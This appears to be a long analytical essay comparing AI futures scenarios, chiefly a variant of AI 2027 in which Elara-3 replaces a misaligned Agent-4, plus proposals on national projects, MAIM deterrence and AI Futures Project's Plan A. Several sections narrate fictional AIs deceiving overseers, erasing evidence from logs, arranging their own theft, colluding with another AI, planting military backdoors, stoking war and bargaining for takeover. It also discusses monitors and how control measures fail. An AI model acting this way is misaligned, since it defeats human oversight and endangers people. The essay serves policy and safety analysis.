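Elaris, the careful company, is losing ground too. It has more compute than OpenBrain, but its main precaution, having its models reason in text, is so inefficient that it finally gives this up under pressure. It uses NeuroMorph's latest research on reading a model's internals to train Elara-3 to think in numbers without the bad behaviour it saw in its earlier attempt. Veld doesn't explain how Elaris gets a competitor's newest results, though the two chief executives are privately discussing a merger by then.

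| Company | Position at the start of 2027 | How its models reason | Share of compute spent on safety, summer 2027 | What happens to its best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | One month ahead | In numbers, from Agent-3 | 3% | The President shuts down Agent-4 |
| NeuroMorph | One month behind | In numbers, from Neuro-2 | 9%, up from 4% | The merged company chooses Elara-3 over Neuro-3 |
| Elaris Labs | One month behind | In text until Elara-3 | 7% | Elara-3 becomes the leading American model |
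| DeepCent | More than six months behind | Not given | Not given | Deep-1 works with Agent-4 and becomes Deep-2 |

The companies start nearly level, but in September OpenBrain has the first superhuman AI researcher, and the others' best hope of catching up is to combine. They are still close enough behind for Elara-3 to replace Agent-4, which makes the rest of the story possible.

### Two AIs test each other

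As in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, and a memo about it by OpenBrain's safety researchers reaches the *New York Times* in October. The news pushes Elaris and NeuroMorph to merge. The new company keeps the name Elaris, NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of it, and NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes its president. The government wants more evidence, so the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other.

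The Department of Energy runs the tests for a week. It isolates the copies of each model so that they can't collude, and gives them both models' complete memories and logs. The AIs carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to design. They try to decode each other's memories, set each other tasks and watch for sabotage.

Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human scientists have to judge between two AIs that are accusing each other, the smarter of which is dishonest, and they can't reach a clear verdict.

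Their report does conclude that if either model is adversarially misaligned, it could probably protect its goals from any further training, so its developer would have to build a new model by different methods. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee chooses a little extra safety training so it can keep using Agent-4. Veld's officials know that extra training probably wouldn't fix a misaligned model, so they must either trust the current model or shut it down.

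The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee applies a much higher standard of proof, and OpenBrain has to fall back on a much less capable replacement. In this scenario, the country gives up less by shutting down Agent-4 because it already has Elara-3, which can keep working under strict controls while experts go on testing it.

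In Veld's scenario, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which had been behind, because Elaris's model looks more trustworthy. In *AI 2027* the same law favours the leading company. After the sale, Elaris has more than 300,000 AI researchers working on Elara-3 and spends 20% of its compute on alignment and control.

### Agent-4 looks for other hosts

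In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 is also running in China by the time the President gives his order. In *AI 2027* it stays at OpenBrain, but here it starts planning to leave once the evidence against it mounts. Escaping alone would give it little compute, no allies and no excuse if it were caught. It helps guard OpenBrain's systems, so instead it lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the evidence of it.

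DeepCent's managers give the stolen model to Deep-1 to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned and expects to lose to whichever American AI wins, so it secretly agrees to work with Agent-4. Agent-4 makes Deep-1 far more capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. When the Americans publish a version of their test results, Deep-2 encourages Chinese experts to doubt them. The experts lean towards thinking that Washington shut Agent-4 down because it wouldn't support American dominance. DeepCent still worries about sabotage and starts freezing its copies of Agent-4, but Agent-4 copies itself to computers in other countries before the freeze is complete.

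In *AI 2027*, officials who worry that a rogue AI could find a foreign ally agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. That system would not be enough in Veld's scenario, where every American copy of Agent-4 stops when the President orders it to, but by then Agent-4 has a government's AI on its side and copies the President can't reach.

On 5 November, Agent-4 publishes its own weights online. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American power. It admits that they have reason not to trust it, but argues that they should trust Washington even less. It says that with its help they could keep up with the United States for a while and press it to stop its intelligence explosion, and that they could monitor Agent-4 and switch it off whenever they liked. It also mentions that some leaders might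 use it to strengthen their own hold on power.

The United States and China can refuse Agent-4 because they have strong models of their own. Other countries don't, so if they refuse it they must depend on the Americans or fall behind. Washington threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that runs Agent-4 and to restrict trade with it. It also offers 15% of its AI compute to countries that let American inspectors check their large data centres for Agent-4. Those countries would get access to Elara-3, but no promise of later models. Close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Israel, get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI, and accept quickly.

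More than a dozen countries refuse, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. Agent-4 helps criminal gangs and hackers become more dangerous, then offers to help the police fight them. As the risk of war grows, many governments let it aim their drones and missiles, and it secretly plants backdoors in other countries' military software. Deep-2 gains control of much of China's military technology. Neither AI manages to get into any country's nuclear command systems.

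In Veld's scenario, terrorists get Agent-4's weights and civilisation survives, although officials in *AI 2027* think that terrorists with the weights of Agent-3-mini, a much weaker model, would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Veld's partial explanation is that nobody can change Agent-4's goals, and it refuses or does poor work when someone's plans conflict with its own. It does have some terrorists start making viruses, but as a threat to use later, and in the meantime it needs governments to run it. If a less careful user could retrain a stolen model, publishing the weights would be far more dangerous than it is in his scenario.

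Even with all these allies, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and most of that depends on turning humans against each other. The United States still has far more compute, so their chance will shrink as Elara-3 improves. They decide to raise tensions as much as they can.

### The settlement

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran threatens more attacks unless America halts its AI progress, and Russia and China warn that continuing could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained a narrow lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to be careful. It argues that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of this and fear retaliation less than humans do, because America will overtake them if they do nothing. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone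 industry but does not retaliate further.

Without a world war to exploit, the two misaligned AIs contact Elara-3 and offer a deal that leaves humanity with Earth and a quarter of space. Elara-3 tells the White House about the deal, but the other countries' leaders hear only about an arms control treaty. The AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements, but it needs special chips that will take nearly a year to make. Until then, the treaty's signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. The economy suffers badly, though the signatories protect the services people use, which need only 13% of the world's AI compute. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

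Veld thinks the treaty could also have collapsed, and then the two AIs would have tried to take over and started a world war. He finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely. He had the treaty hold largely because that version was easier to work out, so the scenario gives little reason to think that humans would usually survive such a race.

### Hurry, early release and variety

In his commentary for AI Futures Project, Veld says a close race makes every company more reluctant to slow down, which he thinks raises the danger. It also brings powerful models to the public sooner, which he thinks probably lowers the danger, and produces a wider variety of them, which he thinks could raise or lower it.

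A company in a hurry has reason to devote more of its compute to capabilities and less to safety. Veld gave this little weight in his scenario because OpenBrain uses only 3% of its compute for alignment in *AI 2027*, where its lead is larger, and the share can't fall much further. His scenario therefore hardly tests the most obvious danger of a close race. If a leader with more time would use 20%, as Elaris does after the government steps in, losing that time could matter a great deal. Hurry still does harm at several points in his story, as when the boards release the new AIs before the engineers are ready and when Neuro-3 goes into use while NeuroMorph still doubts it.

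A rule that applied to all three companies would remove much of this pressure, since none of them would lose to the others by slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, tentatively proposes rules of this kind to control when US developers build AIs above a chosen level of ability. DeepCent would limit how long such a rule could last, because in Veld's scenario it starts more than six months behind but catches up after the thefts. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would also spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported. The group evidently thinks the world can have more rivals without as much hurry.

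Veld thinks early release helps because people see what AI can do, watch the companies more closely and put more money into safety. He thinks this lowers the risk that AIs escape control and the risk that a few people use them to seize power. In his scenario, the job losses and hospital deaths prepare the public and the government to take the Agent-4 memo seriously. The first serious accident kills four people and has a clear cause, so people learn from it without a larger disaster. If it had killed thousands, or if nobody could trace it to an AI, early release would look much worse.

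Veld is unsure about variety because more companies make it more likely that someone builds an aligned AI, and also that someone builds a misaligned one. Suppose that each company has a 30% chance of aligning its model, whatever the others do. With three companies instead of one, the chance of at least one aligned AI rises from 30% to about 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI rises from 70% to about 97%. More companies therefore make the world safer if one aligned AI can protect everyone, but more dangerous if one misaligned AI can ruin everything. Yudkowsky compared the dangerous case to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up.

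Companies don't succeed or fail independently, however. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake. In Veld's story, NeuroMorph's research helps Elaris succeed, and the theft of Agent-2 gives China a misaligned model. Veld thinks aligned and misaligned AIs each have advantages the other lacks, and that the aligned ones might neutralise the misaligned ones or lose to them.

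He also thinks that early differences between models can last. Elara-2 is honest about its own behaviour, so Elaris notices when the model's alignment starts to drift, corrects it, and passes the honesty on to Elara-3. Veld calls this process brittle, because other goals can outweigh an AI's honesty during training. These differences also affect governments. Washington makes better decisions once it consults Elara-3, while governments that rely on Agent-4 or Deep-2 get advice that quietly works against them.

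### Would people react this well?

Kokotajlo liked the scenario but thought so much upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, was a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He took it seriously anyway, because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his team runs. He suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a world war. Until he read the scenario, he hadn't thought carefully about two misaligned AIs cooperating after one had been stolen. He also admitted a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down.

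Readers on the AI Futures Project blog doubted that people would respond as sensibly as they do in the story. One thought four deaths in a hospital would make the news for a day, and that it would take about 10,000 to change anything. This reader cited a survey in which only 28% of people knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. If the public became alarmed, the reader expected it to demand a pause or an end to AI, as many artists already do, and show little interest in alignment.

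Veld replied that groups worried about jobs, copyright and children could ally with the smaller number worried about extinction, and that this was already happening in Washington. He also pointed out that the most drastic steps in his scenario, such as using the DPA, come from the President, and that defence and intelligence agencies tend to understand such threats before Congress and the public. This reply weakens his case for early release, because public alarm matters less if officials act on what the agencies tell them. The White House in *AI 2027* is also well informed, yet its committee still votes to keep using Agent-4. Veld accepted that an inadequate or misguided response was quite plausible.

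His scenario depends on officials getting a lot right in a row. Congress passes a law after four deaths, the President shuts down the best American AI on uncertain evidence and then backs the right company, and the United States holds back after Iran attacks. A mistake at any point could lead to a very different ending.

Another reader thought Veld had neglected the war over chips, in which countries might destroy chip factories to slow a rival. Veld guessed that cyberattacks that ruin chips would do more damage than bombing factories, relative to the political backlash. In a longer draft he had estimated that such cyberattacks would slow AI progress by about 10%, but the reader thought the figure could be much higher. Veld agreed that an attack on Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, was plausible, and had considered writing a separate scenario about it.

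One commenter wanted future scenarios to name real companies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic behave differently and the result might depend on which of them leads. The story supports this point, since its outcome depends on how much the fictional company Elaris cares about its reputation. Another commenter didn't believe that the White House would destroy Agent-4, and expected it to classify the model and keep it as a secret weapon. That would be tempting, because even in late November Agent-4 is a better hacker than Elara-3.

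## What do scenarios expect governments to do with the companies?

In both *AI 2027* and Veld's variant, the President uses the Defense Production Act to take compute from some companies and give it to another. The order determines which company survives and how many separately trained AIs are left to check one another.

Writers differ on what governments will or should do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects Washington to bring the companies into one project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The AI Futures Project recommends a deal under which dozens of companies move forward slowly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, describes five futures and doesn't pick one.

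### One national project

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies could then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought it absurd that a government would leave a start-up in charge of that, and he predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories and the cloud companies that supply their compute to join it more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon, rather than be seized. A few hundred core researchers would then move to a secure site.

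Aschenbrenner thought companies guarded their secrets too poorly to keep Chinese spies out. He saw superintelligence as a military technology and wanted it under a chain of command that answers to courts and elections. He also wanted a comfortable lead over China, so that the project could pause for some months if its AI started to look dangerous.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives this last argument some support. OpenBrain loses its lead when it replaces Agent-4, but the merger leaves it with half the world's compute, and it soon pulls ahead again. Without the merger, it would probably have had to choose between using the safer model and winning the race.

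The merger also leaves OpenBrain's models as the only American ones at the frontier. This does little harm in the story because the merger comes after OpenBrain has shut down Agent-4. Veld's President also waits until Agent-4 is under suspicion, and by then the rival model Elara-3 has helped test it and can take over its work. If Washington had merged the companies six months earlier, OpenBrain's models would probably have become the standard, since they were the best at research. Elaris would have had no customers to please and less reason to keep its models reasoning in text. Elara-3 might never have existed, and officials who distrusted Agent-4 would have had no independent AI to test it with.

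The mergers in the scenarios favor one developer's models. When Elaris and NeuroMorph combine, they choose Elara-3 over Neuro-3, and OpenBrain uses the compute it gains for its own models. A national project could instead train two families of models, keep the teams apart and have each AI inspect the other, but splitting the compute would give up part of the speed that justified the merger.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists precautions for such a project. One team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of development, and a different team would manage the risks. A geopolitics division would plan for military threats, stolen weights and attempts by insiders to seize power. Separating the teams helps only if they also use separate tools. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's human overseers relied on Agent-3 to watch Agent-4, while Agent-4 guarded the servers.

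A single merged project also gives foreign spies one main target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which China could tamper with. Moving researchers to a guarded site wouldn't fix that. Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's military security. If China steals the merged project's model, as it steals Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI may end up on both sides, with no independent American model left to expose it.

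### When the AI obeys the wrong person

If the merger works and the AI does what its controllers want, a handful of people would command the most powerful force in the world. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that a tiny group, or even one individual, could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer these people options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

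The group had told a story about this in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025). It rests on four assumptions:

- Alignment works, so AIs get the goals their trainers intend.
- Nobody else can reliably tell what those goals are.
- One company in one country is far ahead of the rest.
- Its chief executive wants power and will take a chance to get it.

The chief executive has the company's AIs secretly trained to be loyal to him or her personally. Those AIs help build later models, which inherit the loyalty, and the government and military come to depend on them. Members of the group put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator with AI's help at between 2% and 20%, if humans avoid a takeover by the AIs. They saw an additional risk that a small clique would seize power.

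The first two assumptions are in tension, as the group admits. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the chief executive can't be sure of its loyalty either. But the chief executive controls the training and knows what went into it, while a senator or a general sees only a helpful assistant. A chief executive could be wrong about the AI's loyalty and still go ahead.

To an outsider, an AI with a secret loyalty would look much like Agent-4, because both hide a goal from most of the people around them and pass it on to their successors. An inspection by a rival's AI, a published record of the training, or staff who can read the model's reasoning might therefore catch either one. This is why the third assumption matters. When several companies are close together, one of them might find the loyalty in a competitor's product and would have good reason to publicise it, and customers could go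 elsewhere.

Aschenbrenner would guard against an ambitious chief executive by putting the government in charge. This adds people who can watch each other. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee's members can check how the others use the AIs. But this protects the members from each other, and protects everyone else much less if the members agree to keep power.

Courts and elections restrain a government partly because a coup needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate. Plotters also have to fear betrayal by their partners, as Bostrom noted. A committee that commands a loyal AI needs far fewer human partners, so it has much less reason to fear betrayal. The constitutional checks that Aschenbrenner relies on would therefore be weakest when a committee had such an AI, which is also when they would be most needed.

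### Threats of sabotage

A merger would also alarm China, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper opposes an American project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, because its huge data centres would be easy to see and China would be unlikely to let it proceed. If the United States built superintelligence first, it might use it to dominate other countries, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would be a disaster for China, so China would have reason to stop the project even if it completely trusted American engineers to keep control.

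*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of a longer paper, describes a stand-off between rival governments called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Neither government makes an open bid for a monopoly, because each knows that the other could sabotage its AI projects. The possible attacks escalate from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical damage that disables data centres. The paper recommends that governments make this balance safer by telling each other clearly which steps would follow which provocations, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

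MAIM leaves several states with AIs, all held below the level at which one could dominate. It doesn't require a merger, although a government that expects sabotage will want to guard its companies closely. Rivals watch each other's projects from a distance, so a Chinese spy might discover that OpenBrain is training a huge model without learning that the model is deceiving OpenBrain.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists objections from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They doubt that states could see the danger in time, that anyone has drawn clear red lines, and that a conflict would stay limited. They also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

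Governments would find it very hard to detect an intelligence explosion in time if AIs do the research. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has no spy left at OpenBrain when Agent-4 arrives and begins to make about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. A government that waits for good evidence could easily act too late. It could instead treat every very large data centre as a threat. Such data centres are easy to observe, but the United States and China already use them for ordinary business.

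The threat also has to be believable. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can retaliate after an attack, and the attacker knows it, but under MAIM a country must act on uncertain evidence and strike successfully before its rival has finished. Sabotage may only cause a delay. The first American cyberattacks on DeepCent in *AI 2027* achieve little. Bombs would do more damage to buildings, but copies of the weights could survive elsewhere.

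An attack on a nuclear power's soil might also start a war. Veld's scenario comes close to testing this, but the United States takes Elara-3's advice not to escalate after the Iranian drone attack. If governments relied on MAIM, they would all be watching for signs that a rival was about to build superintelligence, and misaligned AIs could easily start a war by planting false evidence. Agent-4 and Deep-2 already work to raise tensions.

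Supporters answer that MAIM describes a situation that already exists and that it could lead to agreements on inspection. This is a reasonable defence, because two governments that can each wreck the other's project have something to trade. The AI Futures Project's own plan relies on much the same threat, but makes it part of an agreement.

### A slow path with many companies

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is written as a story, but the project presents the policies as recommendations and only their consequences as predictions. Without a deal, the companies in this timeline would build superintelligence in 2030. The US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 without merging their companies. Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026. He doesn't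 want "a few giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs" or by one president.

Plan A begins in 2029. According to a summary by the Japanese outlet ITmedia, the two countries stop training new models while people continue to use the existing ones, and by 2030 most other countries have joined a consortium. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to Plan A, explains the next steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. The governments then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help find others. The team expects the search to find about 98.5% of existing chips.

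All of these chips go into licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. Monitoring equipment, which Alexander thinks would take one or two years to get ready, records what the chips are doing. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, engineers design something similar in late 2027, but neither government trusts it enough to sign a treaty. They sign one in 2028, with Consensus-1 to enforce it.

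The companies must also publish their research. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, reads the plan in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) as letting everyone see more or less anything that a researcher at one company can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could run the same experiments. If one government dislikes what it finds, the two governments discuss it and may ban it. People's conversations with AIs stay private. These rules would make it hard for a chief executive to train a secret loyalty into a model, and a company that suspected a competitor's model could examine it without waiting for a President to order a test.

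Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models under a shared limit on ability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Slower progress and open research let other companies catch up. In the mid-2030s everyone stops once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, and the pause can continue if they don't solve it.

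Plan A's safety case rests mainly on control, which means keeping an AI from doing serious damage even if it wants to. In Alexander's account, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each model does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. The connections out of each data centre are so slow that a model would need decades to copy its weights through them, and guards search visitors for storage drives. The companies also have less reason to build models whose reasoning humans can't read, since they are no longer racing.

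The drawback of this openness is that if companies can copy each other's methods, they may all end up using the same ones, and their models may share a hidden fault. Dozens of companies would then give less protection than if they trained their AIs in different ways. In Veld's scenario, Elara-2 stays honest because Elaris rejects a method that its competitors like.

### Cheating, and the end of the deal

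The most obvious way to cheat is to hide some chips. The team calculates that if China hid the 1.5% that inspectors missed, it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. This limits how long the deal can safely last, which is one reason the plan has AI progress continue at a moderate pace.

A government might instead try to train a model secretly across ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that this would take 5–10% of all such devices in the world. A government could hardly use that many people's devices without anyone noticing. The largest successful training run spread across many locations so far reached about 0.1% of the size of a leading model, and it used AI chips.

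Kokotajlo worries more about what happens if one side leaves the deal. The world keeps adding chips during the deal, so a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as the old one and would run much faster. Plan A therefore has each country put the compute it builds after the deal begins where its rival can disable or destroy it. The rival might hold a kill switch, or the new data centres might be built in third countries bordering it, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the other's new machines, and the balance returns roughly to where it began.

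This arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, answers several objections to MAIM. Inspectors can see what the other country is doing, the shared limit provides a clear red line, and nobody has to bomb a nuclear power's territory. But the threat may weaken over time. By 2036 or 2037 in this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and people live on what AIs and robots produce. Destroying the new compute would wreck the economy they depend on, so a government might tolerate a lot of cheating before carrying out the threat. The kill switches would also be an attractive target for any AI or terrorist who wanted to ruin a country.

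In Plan A, countries also agree to let their economies at most double each year. Alexander notes that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could crush China. The countries confine the fastest industrial growth to special economic zones that all parties inspect. *AI 2027* also has special economic zones, where the misaligned AIs build their robots with government permission. Plan A relies on foreign inspectors to prevent this.

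In Plan A, governments give the AIs final control over nuclear weapons and similar powers around 2040, when many people have examined many AIs for a decade and are confident that they are aligned. Humans still make everyday policy. Each country, or perhaps each company, may have given its AIs its own values, and the AIs bargain over the differences. In both endings of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 also ends up with the power of enforcement, but this happens after only a few years, and misaligned AIs help design it.

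### Objections to Plan A

Some readers of Plan A see no emergency and argue that if superintelligence is far off, there is no reason to sacrifice much to delay it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this the loudest objection and in some ways the best. Semafor reported similar criticism from people who want AI to move faster and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. This objection doesn't bear on whether the plan would work if superintelligence were near.

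Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interest. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called this assumption a fantasy. Plan A's argument about China is fairly strong, because China is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. But in the race ending of the same group's *AI 2027*, China asks for a treaty and the US President turns it down, so on the group's own account the main obstacle is Washington, whose cooperation Plan A takes for granted.

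AI Futures Project says that most AI policies fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, but its own story, Plan A, skips the least plausible step. Its authors acknowledge this, and 80,000 Hours reports that they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15% that it would end in total catastrophe even if it happened. He has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would need less trust at the start.

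The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AIs but argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it says a lot about making compute visible and very little about how the parties make decisions. This seems to me a serious gap. Equipment can show that a data centre used more power than its owner declared, but officials still have to agree whether that was a mistake or a secret project. They also have to agree when an AI is safe enough to raise the limit, and each side will suspect the other of favouring its own companies.

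Another reader, commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement, asked why the government doesn't just take over the companies. The reader argued that the Defense Production Act gives it the legal power, that the companies are unpopular, and that the simplest drastic promise may win an election. The reader also doubted that private ownership could survive a deal with China, because a president would make one only if they thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to need it, and then they wouldn't leave it to private companies.

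The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. Governments supervise privately owned nuclear power stations and airlines, and a president who feared any single owner might prefer many supervised ones. But a frightened president with a few weeks to act could well choose a merger, which is quick and doesn't need another country's agreement. A merger would also eliminate the separate companies that Plan A depends on.

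*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, with the full text of an example agreement that would hold superintelligence back until people could develop it safely. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but argues that racing would be worse. Alexander replies to this kind of caution with the history of arms control. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden chips and cheaper training also make any agreement harder to enforce over time. A long ban would therefore have to outlast most such treaties, though Plan A would require solving alignment by a deadline.

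### Five futures with two endings each

Each of these proposals relies on one view of how quickly AI will improve. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* instead presents five scenarios that vary in the speed of progress and in how concentrated the development of the best AIs is. CFG staff developed them with outside experts and drew on other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. In the slowest scenario, Plateau, a shortage of data holds AI back, and models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning. AI agents learn to fool the programs that grade them instead of mastering the tasks. The other scenarios cover an arms race, dominance by a few big companies, international diplomacy and a take-off in which AI speeds up its own development.

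The Plateau scenario, in which AI progress stalls, has held up poorly so far. Kokotajlo points out in 80,000 Hours that the length of coding tasks AIs can complete alone has grown exponentially for years, and that people who say progress has hit a limit have a poor record. The scenario is still a useful reminder that if progress did stall, nobody would need a merger, a threat or a treaty to stop one AI from dominating.

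Each CFG scenario has two endings, showing how the same starting point might turn out well or badly. CFG admits that the axes are imprecise, but they still help to compare the other proposals.

| Proposal or story | Speed of progress | Leading AIs in play | Who controls them | Could a rival expose a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's national project | Fast | One American, perhaps one Chinese | The US government and its contractors | Only a foreign rival |
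| CEO takeover story | Fast | One that matters | One chief executive | No, the rivals are too far behind |
| MAIM | Limited by threats | Several, in rival states | States and their companies | Spies may find the project but not the AI's goals |
| Plan A | Slow by agreement | Dozens of companies' models | Companies, each under its own government | Yes, through open research and AIs that watch each other |

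Fast progress concentrates development, because a company whose AIs do its research can leave the others behind in months. Kokotajlo argues that slowing down and publishing research would be enough to let other companies and countries catch up. If he is right, a government can't expect many capable rivals to last long in a fast race. To keep them, it would have to slow the leader down while the leader was still under government control.

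## Do the copies of one model act as one agent?

The scenarios treat each developer's AI as a single player. OpenBrain has Agent-4, Elaris has Elara-3 and DeepCent has Deep-2, although OpenBrain alone runs 300,000 copies of its model. A country with three developers has three AIs to worry about if the copies of each model share one purpose, but it might have thousands if they don't, and some of those might report the others.

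Veld's variant relies even more heavily on this assumption, because the copies of Agent-4 that serve different governments, gangs and police forces all carry out the same plan.

### The case for a single Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, by September 2027 OpenBrain's staff no longer talk about particular copies, and say "Agent-4 did this" to mean all of them. The scenario itself does the same and justifies it in a footnote. The copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation, so they have few internal factions. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because the research process stops copies all the time and resisting would only get in the way. The collective, and medium-sized groups within it, do try to survive and gain resources, as companies and charities do. Survival helps them get whatever else they want, and groups that neglect it tend to lose out to others. The next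 model, Agent-5, also has a global memory bank, which makes its 400,000 copies something close to a hive mind.

Copies of one model start out with the same knowledge and habits, so each can guess quite well what another would do. But they can still be rivals. If each copy wants its own task to succeed, two copies will compete for the same chips, just as two equally selfish people compete for the same money. The copies are united only if they all want the same thing to happen in the world. *AI 2027* supposes that they do, because Agent-4's drives include making the Agent-4 collective stronger, which it did a lot of in training. That is plausible for a model trained mostly in large teams, but less so for one trained mostly on solo problems.

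Without shared memory, a copy knows only what is in front of it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has just begun to distrust Agent-4 and locks the shared memory, and Agent-4's copies can no longer keep their lies consistent. A developer can therefore make a model's copies act less like one agent by cutting the connections between them. This fails in the race ending because the model helped to set up the separation. The copies of Agent-5 that advise politicians and generals run on separate secure machines, and OpenBrain has trained them specially to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has built in loopholes through which these copies pass anything important to the rest.

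The argument from competition between groups is the weakest. Surviving companies are good at surviving partly because many others went bankrupt over a long time. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 for only about two months before Agent-5 arrives, and for most of that time humans decide how much compute each project gets. They would reward groups that produced results, and might treat a group that hoarded chips as a fault to fix. The footnote also applies the argument to medium-sized groups, but departments in a company try to survive too, often at each other's expense. If competition shapes teams of Agent-4 copies in the same way, it should produce the factions that the footnote says are mostly missing.

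The other half of that argument doesn't depend on competition. Any group with a long-term goal has a reason to keep itself going. But this assumes the group already has a goal of its own, which is the point in dispute.

### Goals from the instructions

In a discussion of one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, one reader took the opposite view. A developer or customer usually gives each copy a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before it starts work. The reader expected most of an AI's goals to come from these instructions, as they do today, while its training and the developer's written rules for its behaviour would mostly set limits. On this view, thousands or millions of separate AIs could run on one set of weights, equally clever but with different goals.

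In the game, the person playing the AIs often had copies with different system prompts conflict with each other. During a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. The reader thought one to four prompts was still far too few.

Compute was very unevenly spread in the game. Nearly all the AIs in one company's data centres ran on much the same instructions, and the few variants worked smoothly together. That company's AIs made up 20% of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions had about 90% of the compute, money and access to powerful people. In practice, the world therefore had one to four AI factions, along with many minor AIs that could cause trouble or raise warnings but had little influence.

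The 90% figure describes how the players set up their world, so it isn't evidence about the real one. The reasoning behind it is still good, because every running copy needs chips, so whoever has most of the chips has most of the AIs.

Some jobs, such as warning humans, need very little compute. One honest copy that humans listened to could have as much effect as the safety team's memo about Agent-4. In the game, the public had access to the best AIs during one phase. Those AIs didn't change the result much, though they might have if the countries had agreed to a pause.

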